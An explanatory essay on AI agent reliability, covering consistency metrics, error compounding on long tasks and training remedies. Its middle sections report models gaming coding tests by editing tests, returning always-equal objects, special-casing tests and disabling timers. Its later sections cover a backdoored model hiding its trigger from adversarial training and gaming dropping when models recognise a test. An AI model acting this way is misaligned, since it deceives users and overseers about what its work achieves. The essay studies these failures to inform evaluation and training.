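In ShellBench, a November 2026 test of everyday office and household tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in at least one of three runs on 75.1 percent of tasks and in all three on 48.8 percent (Faisal, 2026, *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*).

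### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers still need to measure reliability as accuracy improves, because two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. They accept that an agent with 100 percent accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but they say that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks and that researchers will keep making harder tests.

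The objection is somewhat stronger than this reply suggests, because it begins to hold before accuracy is perfect. If the average success rate is a, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is at most k(1 − a), however the failures are distributed. At 99.9 percent accuracy, pass^4 is therefore at least 99.6 percent. Two assistants with that accuracy can differ by at most 0.3 points on pass^4, compared with the 24-point difference between the two assistants that scored 90 percent. A developer whose system is close to 99.9 percent accuracy and who cares about only a few repetitions does not need a separate measure of consistency.

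But the bound weakens as the number of repetitions grows. A shop that handles 10,000 requests a month at 99.9 percent accuracy still makes ten wrong decisions. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether those errors are spread randomly across customers or all involve day-30 returns. At 66.5 percent, Opus 5's average on Thinkingbox, the bound guarantees nothing even for three attempts.

How much consistency a system needs also depends on who acts on its output. Rabanser and colleagues note that people have widely adopted coding assistants even though they are far from reliable, because a programmer reviews each suggestion before using it. An agent that issues refunds by itself has no reviewer. For some work, such as brainstorming, consistency isn't even desirable, because a tool that keeps repeating the same ideas is less useful.

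### Errors add up over long tasks

A long task resembles a series of repetitions, since each step has to succeed. If every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37 percent of the time. For the same task to succeed 90 percent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.9 percent of the time.

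Turning the formula around gives the longest task that a system can complete with an even chance:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a system has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake at 99 percent accuracy per step, 138 at 99.5 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent. Halving the error rate doubles the number of steps, so an improvement that looks tiny on a single-step test can make much longer tasks feasible. Papazov and colleagues' adding networks could need 50 million correct actions in a row, and an even chance of achieving that requires an error rate below one in 72 million.

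The formula assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail, but agents can often recover. For example, if a refund agent enters the wrong order number and the database finds no such order, the agent can try again. If an agent makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of those mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.1 percent, and it completes 100 steps about 90 percent of the time instead of 37 percent. Other methods, described in a later section, compare several attempts at each step and take a vote.

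Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied the same idea to time in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a minute means the work that takes a skilled person one minute. The chance of success then falls by half over a fixed length of task, as the amount of a radioactive substance falls by half over a fixed time. If T₅₀ is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length t is

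S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Ord's model uses an agent's T₅₀, the length of task it completes half the time, to predict the task length for any other success rate. An agent with a T₅₀ of ten hours should succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of 3 hours and 13 minutes, 90 percent of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks shorter than nine minutes. For 99.9 percent, the limit is about 52 seconds. If the model is right, an agent that completes long tasks half the time succeeds nearly every time only on much shorter ones.

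Ord based the model on data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long skilled people take to complete them. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to their success rates to find the task length at which an agent succeeds 50 or 80 percent of the time, which it calls the agent's time horizon. Task length here means how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent works on it.

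A model with a constant failure rate fitted the early data fairly well, but some later results depart from it. At the end of 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes at 50 percent success and 32 minutes at 80 percent. Its estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent. A constant failure rate would predict 80 percent horizons of about 52 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had the longer horizon at 50 percent but a slightly shorter one at 80 percent, so the 50 percent horizon alone would have misled anyone who needed dependable results.

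A mixture of tasks could explain the discrepancy. Suppose an agent's success rate halves with every 30 minutes of task length on half of the tasks, and with every 24 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate then drops to 80 percent at about 21 minutes, mostly because of the first kind, but doesn't reach 50 percent until about two hours. The ratio between the two horizons is nearly six, while Ord's model predicts about three. In this example, as on Thinkingbox, failures are concentrated in some tasks and rare in others, so the length of a task is only a rough guide to whether an agent will finish it.

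METR's estimates have also become less precise as agents have improved. In February 2026 it first estimated the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a range of 6 to 98 hours. The range was wide because METR had too few tasks long enough to make the agent fail. Horizons at high success rates are also difficult to measure, because a 99 percent horizon would require many short tasks scored without mistakes.

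Both Ord's model and the simple formula assume that a mistake does not change the chance of another one. Sinha and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn they named some of the words, and the model had to add those words' numbers to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so it isolates the ability to keep carrying out simple steps. The researchers counted a step as correct if the model added correctly to its own previous total, so an early mistake did not automatically count against later steps.

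Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because the text grew longer. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy on a later turn. Models made more errors when the record contained more errors. This may be because language models learn to continue text in the way it began, and text full of mistakes usually goes on to contain more. Larger models completed more steps but still showed the effect. Models trained to reason before each answer did not show it, and the best of them at the time, GPT-5, could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one go.

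Suppose that an agent makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps until its first mistake, and on 10 percent after that. Its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 37 percent, the same as if the rate had stayed at 1 percent, because the higher rate applies only after a mistake. But the average number of mistakes rises from 1 to about 4.3, and most of them follow an earlier mistake in the same run. An agent that could have repaired one mistake may not be able to repair six. A refund agent that handles a day's requests in a single conversation could therefore do better if the shop started a new conversation for each customer, so that the model no longer reads its earlier errors.

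## How does gaming a specification differ from failing to follow it?

The failures described so far lower a system's score on some test, but a system can also score well and still fail the people who use it. Suppose the shop judges its refund assistant by customers' ratings. If the assistant declines sealed items on day 30, those customers rate it badly, and the shop has reason to look for the fault. If it refunds everybody, including people who return opened items after a year, its ratings are excellent but the shop loses money.

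Declining a refund on day 30 is an ordinary error. Refunding everybody to get high ratings is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated measure while defeating its purpose. The fault is in the measure, because ratings record whether customers are pleased but not whether the shop owed them a refund. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Many researchers call it reward hacking, especially when the measure is the reward used in training.

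### A boat race and a block

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case in which researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. They assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

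Krakovna and colleagues collected about 60 such cases. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. A better reward would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the red block to line up with the blue one. It is easy to overlook these conditions until the failure makes them obvious.

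Krakovna and colleagues point out that flipping the block is a failure for someone who wants stacked blocks but a success for someone testing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm found a way to score highly. They also warn that the same careless reward can become more harmful as algorithms improve, since a weaker algorithm might never find such a trick.

### How many accepted answers are bad?

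Gaming matters most when people rely on a test to decide which answers to accept. Let s be the share of attempts that solve a coding task properly, and g the share that merely fit the visible tests. If both kinds pass, the share of accepted answers that are bad is

g / (g + s)

Suppose 10 percent of attempts solve the task and another 5 percent merely fit the tests. Then 15 percent pass, and a third of the accepted answers are bad. If the task gets harder and proper solutions fall to 1 percent while the gaming rate stays at 5 percent, 6 percent pass and five-sixths of the accepted answers are bad. The system is no more inclined to game the tests than before, but proper solutions make up a smaller share of the answers that pass.

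Retrying doesn't make a passing attempt more likely to be good. With 100 independent attempts at the harder task, the chance that at least one passes is 99.8 percent, but the first one to pass is still bad five times in six. Retrying was safe for the mathematician in the previous section only because a sound proof checker accepts no false proofs, which makes g zero.

In practice g may also rise with difficulty. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a benchmark on which models that did not game the standard tasks sometimes gamed harder versions. Rogero also reports that Cursor, a programming-tools company, checked 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to repair software. Another model reviewed them and classified 63 percent of the successful ones as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out. A copied repair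 may work, so these answers do not count as bad in the calculation, but they are poor evidence that the model could fix a fault nobody has fixed before.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

It is usually hard to tell from a passing score whether a system solved the task or gamed it. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by altering the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written task. They took the tasks from LiveCodeBench (short self-contained problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects). They told the models to put the written task first and not to modify the tests, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. They call the share of tasks passed the cheating rate.

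The "one-off" versions change a single test so that it requires a wrong value. One task is to count the whole numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. Two multiples of 3 between 10 and 20 qualify (12 and 18), but the altered test requires an answer of three. The "conflicting" versions keep the correct test and add one that contradicts it, so the code must return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

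OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent and OpenAI's o3 passed 49 percent.

A model that passes a one-off task may have done so fairly innocently, since programmers often treat the tests as defining what a program should do. That explanation doesn't work for the conflicting versions, where no program that gives one answer per input can satisfy both tests. Some models edited the tests. Others returned an object that counted as equal to everything, tracked how often the tests had called the program and changed the answer accordingly, or wrote code that recognised a particular test and treated it differently. GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

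The boat had no instructions apart from the score, so it broke none. GPT-5, by contrast, had a written task as well as tests, and it passed the tests by violating the task. When a language model games the measure, it is therefore often also failing to follow the specification.

Stricter instructions made a large difference on the short problems. GPT-5 passed 92 percent of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks with a loose prompt, but only 1 percent with a strict one that told it to stop and explain if the tests contradicted the task. With the same strict prompt, o3 still passed 33 percent. The effect was smaller on the SWE-bench tasks, where a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate from 66 to 54 percent and Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50.

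### A model that could identify the intended behaviour

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports gaming on solvable tasks. In one, o3 had to write a fast program whose output the scoring software would compare with a correct answer. The model's code searched memory for the answer the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and disabled the mechanism needed to time the run properly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" each time.

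Gaming occurred in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of METR's tasks and was more than 43 times as common on another, which is about 30 percent. METR suggests that the model may have gamed the second set more often because it could read the whole scoring program, or because those tasks were harder.

On one of these tasks, METR ran o3 20 times with each of several extra instructions and counted how often it planned to game the score. It did so in 16 runs with no extra instruction, 16 when told "Please do not cheat", 14 when asked not to reward hack, and 19 when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to eliminating the gaming.

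One likely reason GPT-5 responded so much better in ImpossibleBench is that its strict prompt let the model stop and report the conflict, whereas o3 still had to submit a program. Another result from Zhong and colleagues fits this explanation. When they let models hand a faulty task to a human and end the attempt, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks dropped from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less, so this option does not work equally well for every model.

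### High scores on visible examples

Gaming and ordinary incompetence can occur in the same piece of work. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents for jobs such as translating scientific documents or repairing software. For each of the ten jobs that started from scratch, the coding agent got a written request and two example cases to test its work on. The researchers then ran the finished agent on six unseen cases, which covered requirements that were stated in the request but missing from the examples.

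Eleven of the 50 agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One of them contained ready-made answers to its two examples, which is clearly gaming. But the gap shouldn't all be attributed to gaming. Of all the runs the researchers traced in this part of the study, 58 percent produced no valid result, nearly always because the agent crashed or ran out of time. An agent that crashes on a new document may come from a builder that tried to meet the specification but couldn't.

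The evidence of gaming is clearer where builders had to improve an agent that already worked. On a benchmark of everyday office tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote an agent that looked for keywords from the visible kinds of task and followed a prepared script for each kind. The agent gained 59.4 points on the visible tasks and lost 15.1 on unseen ones. Wang and colleagues found implementations fitted to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 improvement runs. Across those runs, the average gain was 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on unseen ones.

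Agents built with more examples did not always score higher. On the translation job, three agents built without examples all scored zero, while the average was 34.3 for three built with two examples and 33.2 for three built with four. On a job that turned documents into slides, the average fell from 33.5 with two examples to 15.2 with four, though three agents per condition is too few to conclude that extra examples do harm.

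Improvements made on visible cases sometimes carry over to unseen ones. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026), four coding agents improved existing algorithms for problems such as scheduling jobs on machines. On 180 larger, unseen scheduling problems, their solutions fell short of the reference by 0.45 to 1.08 percent on average, compared with 2.05 percent for the original algorithm. The quality of a schedule is close to what a user wants, which probably left the agents less to exploit than two sample documents did. However, on a route-planning problem, the agent that ranked first in training ranked last on the unseen routes.

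### Rates in 2026

Developers now publish gaming rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model gamed 37.5 percent of a set of impossible coding problems, and 20 percent when told not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 gamed 45 percent, and 37.5 percent when told not to. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3 to 3.8 percent, but Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24 to 31.6 percent. These tasks differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so the percentages are not comparable with ImpossibleBench results.

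Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model cheated successfully in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. It also reports that some training tasks accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials, and that the habit spread to computer tasks that did not reward it. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training runs.

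Low rates may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in about 10 percent of runs on tasks designed to tempt it, against about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. When peralice added a line to one of these tasks stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice describes the work as very tentative. If it holds up, a rate measured in an obvious test will be lower than the rate in ordinary use, which is the one users need to know.

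### Reliable optimisation or failed generalisation?

Some researchers see gaming as a sign that optimisation works reliably but has the wrong target. The boat example supports this view. The boat did very well at what its developers had rewarded, and nothing in its training could have indicated that they cared about the finish line. On this view, the remedy is a better target, and stronger systems should game more because they are better at finding loopholes. The evidence for that prediction is mixed. Rogero cites reports that more capable models game more, with exceptions among GPT models in one case and Claude models in another. Rogero also cites a benchmark with the opposite result.

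The other view is that gaming is another failure to generalise from what people meant. METR observes that o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tasks. The model had presumably learned in training that exploiting the scoring program earns reward, and it carried this over to new tasks where the user wanted something else. In Anthropic's training, password-guessing spread to other tasks, which is direct evidence that such habits can transfer. Correcting one test's scoring would not remove a habit the model learned elsewhere.

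The two views are compatible if they describe different stages. During training, optimisation finds whatever behaviour the measure rewards. After training, the system applies what it learned to requests that may not be scored, and whether it follows them as written depends on how that learning generalises.

The line between gaming and shortcuts is blurry. Rogero, for example, counts the pneumonia model that recognised hospitals as reward hacking. A useful way to separate the two is to check whether the score stays high when the behaviour goes wrong. The boat's score was high while it circled in the lagoon, so a developer watching only the score would have been satisfied. The pneumonia model's accuracy dropped at new hospitals, and the CoinRun agent's score dropped when the coin moved, so developers could detect both faults using their own measures.

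### Does incompetence come from what was rewarded?

In *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, the blogger Ozy Brennan attributes many everyday failures to systems pursuing the wrong target. A hypothetical military drone might shoot a child because it can't aim or can't interpret what its camera shows. Or it might aim perfectly but have learned to shoot people wearing hats, because the soldiers in its training data wore hats and the civilians didn't. Brennan calls the second fault misalignment and argues that people often mistake it for incapability. As a result, they underestimate what a system can do and expect greater capability to fix a fault that it may make worse.

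Brennan's main everyday example is invented facts. Suppose training gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right then scores 0.2 points on average, and "I don't know" scores zero, so training favours guessing. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and guessing would score better than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right was above one half. Brennan gives similar explanations for flattery, which human raters tend to prefer to disagreement, and for coding agents that rewrite tests instead of fixing the program.

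One reader objects that Brennan never defines misalignment, and asks why an ordinary software bug wouldn't count. The objection has some force, because the drone's error and the invented facts have different causes. The invented facts come from a faulty measure that rewards guesses. The drone may have had an entirely correct reward but a training set that failed to separate soldiers from people in hats.

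The argument can still be tested. If a system fails because of what training rewarded, it should already have the skill to do better, and changing the instructions or incentives should bring that skill out without further training. GPT-5's fall from 92 to 1 percent is what Brennan would predict, and so is o3's ability to recognise that its plan went against the user's intention. Invented facts fit the argument less well, because changing how readily a model guesses doesn't give it facts it lacks. Anthropic did find signs inside Mythos 5.1 that it sometimes fabricates knowingly, but the same model declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right and more wrong answers.

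Other failures do not fit this explanation. When Wang and colleagues told builders to write extra test cases and run their agents from start to finish, the average score rose from 39.2 to 48.9 on the translation job, which is within the normal variation between runs, and hardly changed on the slides job. Those builders apparently lacked the skill to produce a working agent most of the time. GPT-5.2's wrong answer to 127 × 82 is also hard to blame on a reward, since no sensible scoring of arithmetic would give a wrong product a higher mark. Brennan's "often" is defensible for flattery, guessing and rewritten tests, but it needs checking case by case.

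### Matching the remedy to the fault

When the measure leaves out something that matters, the developer has to improve the measure. The boat needed points for finishing the race, and the shop should score its assistant's decisions by the refund rule instead of by customers' ratings. People can judge the results instead, but this can have loopholes too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that hovered between the camera and a ball, so the human evaluator thought it had grasped the ball.

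There is also a mathematical limit to what better measures can achieve. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) calls a measure unhackable if raising it can never lower the true value of the behaviour. It proves that, if a system may choose its actions at random with any probabilities, a measure can be unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true value does, or if either the measure or the true value is constant.

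A measure can rank individual replies correctly and still give a higher score to the worse assistant. Suppose the shop values an excellent reply at 10, an adequate one at 5 and a useless one at 0, but its measure gives them 10, 2 and 0 points. An assistant that is always adequate averages 2 points and a value of 5, while one that is excellent 30 percent of the time and useless otherwise averages 3 points and a value of only 3. Choosing the assistant with the higher score would leave the shop worse off. The theorem covers every possible behaviour, but a measure can still be safe for the few behaviours that a particular system can produce.

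Hidden tests can catch a system that fits its work to the visible cases. If they catch nine in ten of the gamed answers in the earlier calculation, g falls from 5 to 0.5 percent. The share of accepted answers that are bad then drops from one in three to about one in 21 on the easier task, and from five in six to one in three on the harder one. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests cut gaming almost to zero, but it also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks, because the tests had helped them find their mistakes. Letting models read the tests but not change them kept most of the benefit of seeing them and stopped models from editing the tests, but not from gaming them in other ways.

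Clearer instructions help when the system can already do the right thing and the request leaves a conflict unresolved. They seem to work best when they give the system an acceptable alternative to forcing a success. For example, the refund assistant should be able to pass a case to a clerk when a customer's message and the order record disagree, and the shop should not penalize it for doing so.

None of this helps a system that can't do the task. It needs more practice on tasks like the ones it fails, or its developers need a better model. Practice also reduces the harm from gaming. If the system games 5 percent of the time, raising proper solutions from 1 to 10 percent cuts the share of accepted answers that are gamed from five in six to one in three. But the practice has to use a measure that the system can't easily game, or training will reward gamed answers too and make them more frequent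 along with proper solutions.

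## Which kinds of training make behaviour more reliable, and which less?

Further training can help a system that lacks a skill. Developers can add examples of past mistakes, reward correct answers, train on inputs chosen to cause failures, or change the penalty for wrong answers. Each method has its own drawbacks, and all of them can unintentionally change other behaviour because they adjust parameters that the system uses for everything it does.

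### Adding examples after a failure

If the refund assistant refuses sealed items on day 30, the shop can add day-30 refunds to the assistant's training set. This will probably fix those cases, but if every added example is a refund, the assistant may also start refunding day-31 returns or approving more refunds when a message is unclear.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has spent over a year trying to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses. In Texas, a driver who approaches a stopped school bus with its signals on must stop and remain stopped.

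A software update caused the first known violations, according to Waymo's account in the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. The update, released in August 2025, added a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while its stop arm was still out.

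Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed new software on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritised getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus. In December the company formally recalled the old software, which had been on 3,067 cars. The recall report describes the change in priorities but doesn't mention new training examples. Waymo also worked with the Austin school district to gather data on different light patterns and conditions, according to its statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

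The violations continued. Austin's schools had documented 19 by late November 2025, and School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* puts the total at 24 by mid-January. Atlanta's schools recorded six. One of the later Austin cases had, at least in part, a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Changing the car's priorities could not have corrected that answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. The board later added a 25 March violation to its investigation.

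In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal.

The fix may still have had an effect. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the repair, whereas the period after it lasted up to a year. If there were three incidents in the twelve months after the fix for every two in the two months before it, the monthly rate would have fallen by three quarters. Outsiders can't calculate the actual change because NHTSA has kept the total confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no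 citations since March, but a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue a ticket. The fix probably removed the fault the engineers had found but left others that led to the same violation.

Waymo first responded to two other faults by restricting its cars. According to NHTSA recall letters, it tightened their weather limits after finding that they might drive into floodwater, and kept them off freeways because they might enter closed construction zones. Restrictions like these don't depend on what the system learns. The shop could similarly send every day-30 return to a clerk until it has retrained and tested the assistant.

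### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics with known results or code with tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, often eight, and the program marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. It can reward only answers the model has produced, so it mostly strengthens what the model could already do.

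Suppose a model solves one problem on 60 percent of attempts and another on 10 percent. After training, it solves the first on 95 percent of attempts and never solves the second. The model has become more reliable, since its average success on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 35 to 47.5 percent and its average chance of succeeding on all of four attempts (pass^4) rises from 6.5 to 41 percent. But it has also become less capable, since its average chance of at least one success in 16 attempts (pass@16) falls from 91 to 50 percent.

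Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better on single attempts than their base models, the versions from before this training, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percent ahead at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could.

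Training with only a few attempts per problem helps explain the loss. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, 256 attempts have a 92 percent chance of including a success, but eight attempts have only an 8 percent chance. Training therefore rarely has a right answer to reward, and updates on other problems can make the rare solution even less likely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the lost problems are concentrated among those the base model rarely solves.

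Other researchers dispute Yue and colleagues' conclusion that this training adds no new reasoning. One objection is that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and finds that the trained models then do better than the base models at every number of attempts. The objection matters for mathematics, where a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. It is less convincing for programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass all the tests and Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern. They had also checked the base model's reasoning on some of the hardest problems, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 school-mathematics problems they examined.

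Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model can learn to solve new problems even while its pass@256 falls. They trained a small mathematics model for 20 rounds on the same set of problems. Between the fifth round and the last, its average pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight of its answers were wrong, its pass@256 on hard tests rose above the base model's. Much of the loss therefore comes from continuing to train on problems that the model can already solve.

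*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that greater reliability on single steps can also make longer problems solvable. If a model's success rate on each step of a ten-step problem rises from 50 to 90 percent, its chance of solving the whole problem rises from about one in a thousand to about one in three. A researcher who sampled only a few hundred attempts before training would probably conclude that the model had gained a new ability, although it could already do each step half the time.

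In the largest recent comparison, most of the gain still came from using existing abilities better. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models on physics and mathematics with the versions they started from, which had already learned to reason at length. The tests limit how many tokens a model may write, and an unfinished answer scores zero. With tight limits, 82 percent of the change in scores came from whether the models finished in time. Among 16 models whose earlier versions nearly always finished, the physics score rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points because finished answers were right more often, and by only 0.2 points because more answers were finished. Problems that the earlier version had failed all eight times added at most 2.1 points on any test set.

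These experiments used fairly small open models, and the leading companies' training runs are much larger, so the results may not apply to the best current systems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a middle position that training strengthens what a model can already do but may also produce new behaviour on problems just beyond its ability.

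This training mostly improves reliability. Yue and colleagues found that it increased the number of problems with success rates near 100 percent, but also the number with a rate of zero. Raising a problem's success rate from 80 to 95 percent raises its pass^4, the chance that four attempts all succeed, from 41 to 81 percent. Losing a problem that the model solved 20 percent of the time lowers that problem's pass^4 by only 0.16 percentage points. This trade should benefit the refund desk, which uses the first answer, but might not benefit a mathematician who can check any number of attempts.

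Current models still differ greatly in how consistently they succeed on the same tasks. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded on 28 percent of single attempts and Kimi K3 on 29 percent. Over eight attempts, Gemini succeeded every time on 18 percent of tasks and Kimi on none. According to *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Kimi K3 also solved 94 percent of Thinkingbox's business tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 18 percent every time. Training that concentrates probability on right answers could help such a model a lot, because it can already find them. Its developers could also make it look better than it is by quoting only the 94 percent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises developers to use pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about capability, and to say so whenever they switch between the two.

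### Training on inputs chosen to cause failures

In adversarial training, a person or program searches for inputs that make the system fail, and developers train the system on what the search finds. In *Worst-case guarantees* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that if one failure could be catastrophic, an adversary should look directly for the rare inputs that random examples miss. He wanted the system to avoid unacceptable behaviour on every input, which is easier than being right on every input because a system can often avoid such behaviour by declining to act.

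*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model continued stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which someone got hurt. Contractors, some using a tool that suggested changes to the text, looked for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers trained the classifier on the results. The time a contractor needed to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

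Doubling an attacker's work is useful, but the team had hoped for a classifier with no failures that anyone could find, and Redwood later acknowledged that it had fallen well short. The classifier still failed on some randomly sampled stories, and adversarial training had not reduced the rate of those failures.

Later systems did better against known attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic trained filters on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden requests, including disguised ones. The share of automated attacks that succeeded fell from 86 to 4.4 percent, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points and running costs by about 24 percent. But an attacker who studies a defence can do much better than a fixed set of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences,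 several of which relied on adversarial training. These attacks beat most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time, although the original tests had shown success rates close to zero.

Adversarial training can also hide a fault. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained a model to misbehave when its prompt contained a certain trigger. They then searched for other prompts that caused the misbehaviour and trained the model not to misbehave on those. The model learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, and still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. A developer who didn't know the trigger would have seen the failures disappear.

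### Rewards for guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace invented facts to two stages of training. In pre-training, a model can learn spelling from its regularities, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from their name. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know. But most of the benchmarks developers compete on give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so developers who aim for high scores keep rewarding guesses. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, and expect little from adding a few separate tests for invented facts.

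In an example OpenAI published with the paper, its model o4-mini answered 24 percent of short factual questions correctly and 75 percent incorrectly, and declined to answer 1 percent. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and declined to answer 52 percent. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

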